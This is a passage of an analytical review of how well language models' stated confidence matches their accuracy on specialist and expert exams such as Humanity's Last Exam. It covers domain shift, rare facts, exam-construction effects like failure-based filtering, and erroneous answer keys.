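Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that calibration on general questions will carry over to specialist ones. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues argue that training should remove any easily corrected miscalibration from a base model. But their argument applies to an average over all the training text, in which errors on different subjects can cancel. A small specialty also contributes very little to the total loss that training minimizes, so poor calibration there barely raises it.

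Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that calibration on a whole question set can hide large errors on individual topics. They corrected the P(True) scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so that the scores were calibrated on each of several question sets, then checked each topic separately. Taking square roots of their published figures gives an RMS calibration error of about 0.25 for the worst topic in MMLU and about 0.66 for the worst topic in PopQA, a set of short questions that are mostly about obscure people, places and works. The worst of several dozen topics will look bad partly by chance, but chance alone can't explain an error of 0.66.

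Correcting the scores topic by topic reduced these errors but left others. On computer security, 87 answers had a corrected confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so they looked well calibrated overall. But in 34 of the 87, the model's written reasoning had treated more than one answer as plausible, and only 50.0% of those were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so on an exam made up of questions like the 34, confidence would exceed accuracy by about 26 points.

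### An early experiment

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) documented this kind of failure in a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying Wikipedia passage. The model got 81% right on new SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% on five other sets in the same format. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar sets, but still too high. When its confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other sets.

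They then mixed SQuAD questions with questions from one other set and let the model decline to answer. When the model's own probabilities decided which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers correct. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 75%. They also trained a small additional model to predict errors, using SQuAD and an unfamiliar set that was not in the test, and this raised the share to 56%. When all the test questions came from a single source, the model's own probabilities ranked its answers about as well as the additional model did. Mixing sources caused most of the damage to ranking, because a wrong answer from an unfamiliar set could have the same confidence as a right answer from SQuAD.

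That model had trained on one narrow set of questions, whereas current language models have trained on text from nearly every field. A specialist question probably concerns something their training text seldom mentions, and is rarely of an entirely new kind.

### Thin coverage of rare facts

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can only guess at an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, if its training text doesn't contain it. Specialist fields are full of such facts, from catalogue numbers to the dates of court decisions.

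Kalai and colleagues show how many errors to expect, using an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the statements about birthdays in a large sample of text concern people whose birthdays appear only once. Then there is roughly a 20% chance that the next such statement will concern someone whose birthday has not appeared at all. The share of facts seen only once therefore estimates how much remains unseen. They call it the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, and prove that with at least 99% probability a base model's error rate satisfies

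$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at one threshold. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With 100 million training examples, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02. If the singleton rate were 20%, a well-calibrated base model would make errors on at least about 18% of birthdays.

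Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version without questions or "I don't know" answers. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. They also halved that rate in some cases by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, but this made calibration worse.

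The theorem concerns errors rather than overconfidence. A base model that knew nothing about a person's birthday could give each date a probability of 1/365. It would nearly always be wrong, but its confidence would match its accuracy. Thin coverage therefore explains why accuracy falls on rare facts, but not why confidence doesn't fall with it.

Some evidence suggests that models' confidence doesn't fall far enough on less popular facts. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention, compared the most popular third of its facts with the least popular third. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini both had lower ECE and better Brier scores on the popular facts, under every scoring scheme tested. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a proposed law under which errors become steadily more frequent as facts become less popular, while confidence falls by less than it should.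 However, popularity is only a stand-in for specialism, because a specialist question may concern a very common fact, such as the interaction between warfarin and aspirin, which pharmacology textbooks routinely cover.

### Familiarity mistaken for knowledge

A question can contain familiar words and still have an obscure answer, such as a question about a very rare side effect of a famous drug. Psychologists have found that people judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the question feels, so a question like this would mislead them. A language model could make a similar mistake if its confidence depended on how often the question's terms appeared in its training data.

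Models carry information about familiarity before they answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a familiarity score from the internal activity of twelve chat models, and tested them on 1,440 Polish names, ranging from little-known to famous, along with invented ones. The scores separated real names from invented ones in every model family. In the two families adapted to Polish, they also rose with a name's popularity, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the correlation was at most 0.11. Obscure names scored almost as high as famous ones in those models, so the score would give little warning that they couldn't answer a question about a real specialist term.

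Familiarity is also a poor indicator of truth. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probability a model gives to particular words in statements about where cities are. For Llama 3.1 8B, this probability averaged 0.236 in true statements, 0.229 in false ones and about 0.02 in statements about synthetic places.

Neither experiment measured confidence in an answer. They make the explanation plausible, but don't show that familiarity causes overconfidence on specialist questions.

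### Plausible wrong options

On an easy multiple-choice question, a model can often eliminate the wrong options without knowing much about the right one. Specialists who write exams for other specialists try to prevent this by using wrong options that only a well-informed person can reject. Accuracy then falls, but confidence may not, especially if it comes from the probabilities of the answer letters. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* that rescaling those probabilities to add up to one turns them into relative preferences among the options. A model can strongly prefer one option without having good grounds to think it correct.

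The computer-security example fits this explanation, since accuracy at the same confidence was 41 points lower when the model had described several answers as plausible. But Fedorova and colleagues grouped the questions by what the model wrote, not by how an examiner had designed the options, so some of those questions may have been hard for other reasons. A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed and change only the wrong options.

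### Training that rewards guessing

Under ordinary grading, guessing always has a higher expected score than leaving a question blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune language models to do well on tests graded this way, which teaches the models to guess. These tests include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

This habit of guessing does little harm on general questions, where most answers are right anyway, but it produces many errors on specialist ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, and told them to answer only if confident. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and about half wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but it got only about 22% wrong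 because it declined to answer far more often. How often a model guesses therefore depends on more than how much it knows, as one would expect if training shapes the habit. Scores on general benchmarks were also a poor guide to performance on this test. Llama 3.1 405B did better than several newer models that beat it on those benchmarks.

Rewarding guesses explains why models answer when they shouldn't, but it doesn't directly explain why they state high confidence in their answers, since a grader who looks only at the answer gives no extra reward for stating 95% instead of 40%. There is more direct evidence that post-training contributes to high token probabilities. Müller and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions from school to graduate level, and found that tuning them to follow instructions made them put nearly all their probability on a single option. Further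 training for reasoning had the same effect, although working through the problem seemed to reduce it in models from some developers.

A model whose confidence is always close to 1 shows the hard-easy effect in its most extreme form. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is about equal to its error rate, so the gap is about 5 points on a test where it gets 95% right and 50 points on one where it gets half right. Such a model would look well calibrated on easy science questions and badly calibrated on GPQA, even though its confidence is equally uninformative on both.

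### Shifts in level and losses of ranking

Confidence can become miscalibrated on specialist questions in two ways. Its level may shift while more confident answers remain more likely to be right. Replacing each confidence $c$ with $g_{D'}(c)$, the accuracy observed at that confidence on marked specialist questions, then restores calibration, as it did for Model B in the earlier ten-answer example. Alternatively, more confident answers may be hardly more likely to be right than less confident ones, so that $g_{D'}$ is nearly flat. The same replacement then gives a score as uninformative as Model A's.

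The model in the example of familiar and rare material has both faults. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.55 would make it calibrated on the specialist test, but it would still give the same confidence to answers on familiar material, which are right 95% of the time, and answers on rare material, which are right 45% of the time. Separating them requires new information, such as whether the material is rare.

Li, Shung and Stadie (*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, 2026) observed a shift in level between two sets of medical cases. In one, the model chose among four abdominal diseases for real emergency patients. In the other, built from medical licensing questions (MedQA), it had the harder task of naming the diagnosis itself. They trained a confidence estimate for Qwen3.5-9B on one set and tested it on the other, estimating before the model answered whether the available evidence was enough for a correct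 answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC before training | AUROC after | Brier score before training | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cases | Licensing cases | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.268 | 0.189 |
| Licensing cases | Emergency cases | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.124 | 0.167 |

Training on either the emergency cases or the licensing cases improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the other set, but its average confidence stayed near the success rate of the training set. After training on the emergency cases, the model was overconfident on the licensing cases. After training on the licensing cases, it was so underconfident on the emergency cases that its Brier score was worse than before training. Both sets were medical, so shared subject matter was not enough to make the model's average confidence match its success rate on the new set.

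If the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy on general and specialist questions, mixing the two makes confidence a less reliable way to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, as Kamath and colleagues showed in mixed tests. No single adjustment to the scores can then be right for both, so the system has to recognize which kind of question it is answering.

### When should calibration carry over?

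According to the formula, calibration should carry over if the new questions have the same mix of groups at each confidence level, with the same accuracy in each group, or if the model is calibrated within every group that matters. No one can check all possible groups, so in practice researchers check whether two sets of questions are similar in format, difficulty and the kind of thinking they require.

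Fedorova and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They fitted a simple correction to Qwen3-8B's confidence on MMLU, where the model got 83% right, and applied it to three other sets. The table gives Brier scores, with a correction fitted on the test's own questions for comparison:

| Tested on | Accuracy (%) | No correction | Correction from MMLU | Correction from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
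| MMLU-Pro | 75 | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA | 62 | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| PopQA | 21 | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.148 |

The correction made using MMLU worked almost as well on MMLU-Pro as one made for MMLU-Pro itself. It helped somewhat on TriviaQA and made calibration worse on PopQA. Of the three, MMLU-Pro is the closest to MMLU in both format and accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the effects of format and accuracy. Few PopQA questions need professional training, so the failure there isn't evidence that the correction fails on expert questions.

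Corrections based on signs in the model's written reasoning, such as expressions of doubt, carried over better. One such correction, fitted on MMLU, lowered the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.245. Sorting answers by signs of doubt may produce groups whose accuracy changes less between question sets, as the formula requires.

Other attempts to transfer confidence estimates between question sets mostly fit this pattern. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers reading a model's internal activity worked reasonably well on new questions of the same type, but not consistently when moved from factual questions to mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no stable benefit across factual recall, logic and mathematics. However, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence learned on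 mathematics did carry over to factual questions. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a training method that did better than others on trivia lost its advantage on biomedical questions.

Transfer can also fail because a confidence threshold is too strict for the new benchmark. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on MMLU-Pro and applied them to the harder part of ARC, a school science test. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the threshold was so strict that no answers met it.

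## What happens to confidence on expert exams that span many disciplines?

On broad expert exams, models' accuracy usually falls much further than their confidence. The best-known evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam. For each question, the model explains its reasoning, gives a final answer, and then states a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the answer and compares it with the official one. The main measure is the RMS calibration error over the whole exam.

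Phan and colleagues reported these results when they launched the exam in early 2025:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |

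When a model gets nearly everything wrong, its calibration error is roughly its average confidence, so GPT-4o must have averaged around 90% confidence on questions it almost never answered correctly. Part of the low accuracy was deliberate, because the exam's organizers rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

The single error figure covers an uneven mix of subjects. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, 41% of the questions are mathematics, 11% are biology or medicine, and 4% are engineering. A doctor or an engineer therefore learns little from this figure about models' confidence in their own field.

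### The same models on school arithmetic

A model might be overconfident on a hard exam because it always states the same high confidence. To check this, Han, Lee and colleagues (*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, 2025) gave four OpenAI models both Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and asked for confidence in the same way on both.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K confidence (%) | Exam accuracy (%) | Exam confidence (%) |
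|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 8.0 | 93 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 | 100 | 13.4 | 96 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 99 | 18.1 | 77 |
| o3 | 96.7 | 84 | 20.3 | 55 |

o1 looks almost perfectly calibrated on GSM8K, with an error of 4 points, and has an error of 83 on the expert exam. Its accuracy fell by 88 points between the two tests and its confidence by 7. In other words, confidence fell by about 0.08 points for each point of accuracy lost. The figure was 0.05 for o3-mini, 0.28 for o4-mini and 0.38 for o3. A calibrated model would have a figure of 1. The comparison can't tell us how much of the problem is specialist knowledge, since the exam's questions are also far harder in other ways.

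o3 had a calibration error of 34 on the exam, which appeared to be a large improvement. Han and colleagues compared it with a very low standard, which they created by keeping each model's answers and replacing its confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100.

| Model | Error with the model's own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 42 |
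| o4-mini | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 34 | 36 |

The first three did much worse than random numbers, and o3 was not significantly better. Its stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale, and its more confident answers were not visibly more likely to be right.

Random confidence scores well here because it averages 50%, which is closer to a low accuracy than 93% is. If confidence is uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to correctness, and the model's accuracy is $a$, then the accuracy at every confidence level $u$ is also $a$, and the expected error is

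$$\sqrt{\int_0^1 (u-a)^2\,du} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-a\right)^2}$$

The formula gives 41 points for o3 and 51 for o1. Han and colleagues' figures are 4 to 6 points lower than the formula's for all four models, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it shows that a model can greatly reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidence, without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

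On GSM8K, the same habit made o3 underconfident by 13 points on average, with a calibration error of 24. Changing the prompt to request an explanation of the confidence score reduced the error to 9, because o3 stopped giving scores below 50%, although it didn't provide the explanations. Accuracy stayed at about 97%.

### Better confidence or better accuracy?

Calibration errors on the exam have fallen considerably since then. Phan and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard with Scale Labs. On 24 November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second had 46.5% and 20, and the third had 46.4% and 51. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was fourth with an accuracy of 46.1%, but its calibration error was not listed.

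These errors are hard to compare with the launch results because a rise in accuracy shrinks the error even if the model's confidence stays the same. As with Chhikara's results, adding the error to the accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence when most of the error is overconfidence. For the four models that Han and colleagues tested, this estimate is within 3 points of the true figure. It can be too high for a model whose calibration varies a lot between confidence levels.

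| Model or leaderboard place | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error | Error expected from random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 94 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 | 38 |
| First, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 94 | 29 |
| Second, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 67 | 29 |
| Third, November 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 97 | 29 |

The leading entry's calibration error is 50 points lower than GPT-4o's, and its accuracy is 52 points higher. Its average confidence was probably about as high as GPT-4o's, so the higher accuracy would explain the whole improvement. The same is true of the third entry. Both entries have a higher calibration error than random confidence would produce.

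The second entry has almost the same accuracy as the third but less than half the error, so it must have stated much lower confidence on average. An error of 20 is compatible with an average confidence anywhere from roughly 25% to 70%. Of the 53 entries with a published error, the second is the only one whose error is clearly lower than random confidence numbers would produce, though o3 and one other entry are about level with them. The second entry's low error doesn't show that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model with 46.5% accuracy that stated 50% for every answer would have an error of only about 4 points, plus some noise from the binning.

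The leaderboard as a whole shows the same pattern as the top entry. Grouping the 53 entries by accuracy gives:

| Accuracy | Entries | Average accuracy (%) | Average error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3 | 79.9 | 86 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4 | 60.5 | 79 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2 | 44.5 | 86 |

From the bottom group to the top one, average accuracy rises by 35 points and average calibration error falls by 35. Some developers have produced models that state lower confidence, which reduces the average confidence in the middle row. But there is no sign of a general fall in confidence among the models that do best on the exam. Error also falls when the exam's questions are corrected. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% on the original exam to 48.2% on a revised version, and its error fell from 56 to 49.

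Most of the improvement in calibration error therefore comes from models answering more questions correctly. Users still get fewer confident wrong answers, but the improvement is of little help in predicting calibration on the next exam that is too hard for the model. If the top entry's average confidence really is around 94% and stays there, its calibration error will return to the 80s on any set of questions where it gets only a tenth right.

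Calibration also depends on the type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models that did well as a group on LifeEval, where the difficulty is clear from each question. Humanity's Last Exam includes questions without such a hint, such as one about hummingbird tendons. On that exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence seems to have averaged over 90%, while it got about a fifth of the answers right.

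The questions have been public since launch, so developers of later models could have trained on them, deliberately or not. A model that has memorized an answer is right to be confident in it, but its calibration on that question doesn't show how well calibrated it is on new ones. The organizers hold back a private set of questions to detect memorization, but the leaderboard does not report results on it. The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a revised version of the exam. Its September 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which could raise calibration errors again even if the models stay the same.

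### Twelve models on standard and hard tasks

Humanity's Last Exam has no easier counterpart, but *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared easier and harder tasks in one study. It tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight areas, including mathematics, science, coding and understanding people. The easier tasks came from BIG-Bench and the harder ones from more recent benchmarks. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including how much effort it had spent and how able it was to solve the task.

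The overconfidence gap for confidence was larger on the hard tasks for all 12 models. On average it rose from 0.20 to 0.42. The table shows six of them, with the corresponding gap for effort, which the researchers reversed so that low effort counts as a prediction of success:

| Model | Confidence gap, standard | Confidence gap, hard | Effort gap, standard | Effort gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
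| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 30B (chat version) | 0.17 | 0.57 | −0.19 | −0.05 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly underconfident on the standard tasks and clearly overconfident on the hard ones, as the hard-easy effect predicts. It had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the 12 models on the hard tasks because its confidence was lower, unlike at the top of the exam leaderboard. It got 28% right, compared with 39% for GPT-5.2 mini, whose gap was nearly twice as large.

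The absolute size of these gaps is less reliable than the direction of the change, which was the same for all 12 models. A rating of 9 out of 10 is not quite the same as a 90% probability of being right. The researchers also converted ratings to probabilities by rescaling each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. If a model never gave a rating below 7, its 7s would count as 0% confidence.

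The result is also about hard tasks in general. About 40% of the roughly 3,300 questions in the hard set come from Humanity's Last Exam or AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test of specialist facts. The rest include competitive programming, moral judgements, reasoning over very long documents, and general subject questions translated into languages such as Wolof and Zulu. A model may fail a question in Wolof because it reads Wolof badly, even if the subject is familiar. The published gaps cover the whole hard set, so they can't show whether expert knowledge raises overconfidence more than other kinds of difficulty do. For the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers also required an exact match with the official answer. This is stricter than the exam's usual marking and may have made the models look more overconfident than they were.

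### Why effort can predict failure better than confidence

Other ratings often predicted wrong answers better than confidence did. On the hard tasks, the best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 6.7 points higher than confidence for commercial models and 8.9 points higher for open ones. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results guarantees some advantage, but the best was usually effort or ability, and adding effort to confidence significantly improved the prediction of failure in every model.

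One reason is that effort ratings were spread across the whole scale, while ratings of confidence and ability bunched near the top. If nearly every answer gets a 9, confidence ratings are little help in ranking them. Effort ratings also seem to reflect how hard a task is for the particular model. Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, and effort still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues accounted for answer length and outside ratings of difficulty. A model could produce these results without real insight into its own workings, for example by having learned from its training text that certain kinds of problem take a lot of work. The researchers leave open whether models have such insight.

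Effort was usually the best predictor on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, where a lot of effort may be a sign that something has gone wrong. Confidence and ability were better predictors on tasks that mainly required recalling a fact, because recalling the wrong date takes no more effort than recalling the right one. Humanity's Last Exam includes both kinds of task.

The smaller overconfidence gap of effort ratings is weaker evidence in their favour than their better ranking. Reversed effort ratings tend to be lower than confidence ratings, and on tasks where models mostly fail, any lower rating reduces the gap, as happened with o3. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed this with pleasantness ratings, which had a low calibration error because they stayed near the middle of the scale whether the answer was right or wrong.

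The advantage of effort also depends on mixing subjects. The main AUROC figures pool all eight areas, so a rating gets credit for separating areas where the model does badly from those where it does well. When the researchers analyzed each area separately, confidence won most often on hard mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks, and also across areas for GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who asks a strong model only about mathematics may therefore gain nothing by asking it about effort instead of confidence.

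Difficulty affected the level of confidence more than the ranking. Failures were easier to predict on recall tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks, but once the researchers accounted for task type, failures on hard tasks were not significantly harder to predict than failures on standard ones. Among reasoning tasks alone, however, failures on the harder tasks were more difficult to predict, so difficulty seems to have affected both level and ranking there to some extent.

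In a further experiment on the hard tasks, the models could decline to answer. Some prompts merely offered this option, while others first asked for a rating of expected confidence or effort. The table gives the percentage of questions that two models declined:

| Model | Rating requested first | AA-Omniscience | Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | Humanity's Last Exam, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
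| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 55 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Confidence | 58 | 36 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Effort | 61 | 67 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | None | 53 | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | Confidence | 54 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | Effort | 54 | 27 | 12 |

When not asked for a rating, both models declined about half of the specialist factual questions but far fewer of the expert mathematics and science questions. Perhaps a missing fact is easier to notice than a flawed derivation, since a model can nearly always write some plausible steps towards an answer. Asking Claude to estimate effort first greatly changed its behaviour on the mathematics questions. Across the whole hard set, the answers it gave were 32% accurate with no rating, 35% after a confidence rating and 39% after an effort rating. For GPT-5.2 mini, the figures were 45%, 46% and 46%. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved. Its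 effort ratings ranked its answers better than its confidence ratings did and helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it still answered those questions.

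## How much of the gap comes from how expert exams are built?

Some of the overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam may come from the exam rather than the models. The organizers admitted only questions that leading models got wrong, some of the official answers are mistaken, and the questions are much harder, as well as more specialised, than those on general tests. Each of these would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, even in a model that is at least as well calibrated on specialist subjects as on others.

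### Keeping the questions that models fail

Before any reviewer saw a submitted question, the organizers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A free-text question advanced only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues received over 70,000 submissions, and about 13,000 passed. Human reviewers then chose the questions for the public exam and a private set.

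The best questions won $5,000 each, so contributors had good reason to keep trying until the models failed. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organizers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of answer options when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

This kind of selection can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right. An examiner then keeps only the 200 it got wrong and asks them again. If the model repeats its answers, it gets all 200 wrong at a confidence of 0.8, an 80-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The model hasn't changed, and the questions contain no sign that someone selected them.

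The gap is smaller if the model's answers vary. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across the 1,000 questions, between being right the first time and being right on a second attempt. On the 200 questions that the examiner kept,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.8\,(1-\rho), \qquad \text{gap} = 0.8\,\rho$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Accuracy on the kept questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
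| 0.2 | 64 | 16 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 |

The same formula applies to a second model that wasn't used in the filtering, provided it also answers the 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right. Here $\rho$ measures how far the two models make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar text may share a misconception, in which case the second model also shows part of the gap. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the filter would not change the second model's calibration.

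Phan and colleagues' launch results allow a rough comparison between four models that the organizers used to filter questions and four that they did not. The filter models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) had an average calibration error of 86, while the others (Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) averaged about 81. Most of that small difference comes from accuracy. Adding accuracy to error, as before, suggests an average confidence of about 91% for the filter models and 88% for the others. Being in the filter therefore made little difference, either because selection matters little or because the models make such similar mistakes that questions chosen to defeat some of them defeat the others too.

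Low accuracy on the exam doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the way the exam was built. GPT-4o got 2.7% right on questions that it had nearly always failed before. It would get such a score whether it could answer most of the submitted questions but repeated its mistakes on the rest, or could answer hardly any of them.

The submission counts do show that selection can't be the whole explanation for the filter models. On average, each of them must have failed nearly all of the 13,000 questions that passed, which is about 19% of the 70,000 submissions. GPT-4o therefore got at most about 81% of the submissions right. Its average confidence was around 92% on the final exam and was presumably no lower on the easier questions that the filter removed. So it was probably overconfident by at least 10 points before any selection took place. The true figure is likely to be a good deal higher,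 because a single correct answer from a stronger model such as o1 was enough to exclude most questions. (The submissions were not a neutral sample either, since their writers were trying to defeat the models.)

A direct test would be to collect confidence ratings on a random sample of the rejected submissions. Combining these with ratings on the questions that passed, weighted by each group's share of all submissions, would give the gap on everything experts submitted. The organizers have not published such a figure.

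People also filter questions by model failure outside exams. For example, someone might try a cheap model first and give a better model only the questions the cheap one failed. Calibration on those questions is the relevant figure for that person, even though it exaggerates how overconfident the better model is in general.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose that a random 20% of an exam's official answers are wrong, and that a model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.9. If the model never gives the same wrong answer as the exam, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so it looks overconfident by 18 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. These errors lower the scores of good models more than those of bad ones. A model that is right 10% of the time would lose only 2 points.

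But the filter makes wrong keys more common among the questions that pass. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question can pass even if the models know the answer. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys and that nearly all of these passed. They would then make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed.

Human reviewers had to catch these errors, but the organizers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI tools for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set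 of questions that had passed its checks.

The exam's organizers reported lower figures. They had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and after the first sample they removed or revised questions with similar problems. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives a final estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answer keys. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18% after several reviewers discussed each question with its author. It rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's result.

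Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts it takes to overrule an answer key. The organizers describe cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. They also say that some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are fair points, but they also weaken the exam as a test of calibration. If well-qualified experts can't agree on an answer without a discussion, a model that gives the rejected answer with 90% confidence has made a different kind of mistake from a model that invents a fact.

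The organizers' longer-term response is HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version of the exam, which Phan and colleagues say has had a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts. They intend researchers to move to it once models approach the original's "noise ceiling", the score beyond which faulty questions prevent further progress. If 15% to 18% of the keys are wrong, that ceiling is about 82% to 85%. HLE-Rolling can't show how much the wrong keys affected calibration, because it also includes new, harder questions.

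### What happened when researchers repaired the exam

*HLE-Verified*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Alibaba, including members of its Qwen model team, provides the best evidence on wrong answer keys. The researchers reviewed all 2,500 questions, kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain. One of the original questions described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key listed the reticular formation as the site of the damage, and the researchers corrected it to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Under the old key, a model that answered "midbrain" with high confidence was scored as confidently wrong.

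Many of the 1,143 revised questions needed changes only to the explanation that accompanies the answer, so the researchers measured the effect on scores separately for questions where they had changed the wording or the answer key. Comparing the gains on these questions with the gains on the whole exam implies that these made up about 26% of the text-only questions tested. The last column of the table uses that share to estimate each model's accuracy on the other questions.

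| Model | Error on all questions, before → after | Error on repaired questions, before → after | Accuracy on repaired questions, before → after (%) | Estimated accuracy on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 | 14 → 52 | 40 |
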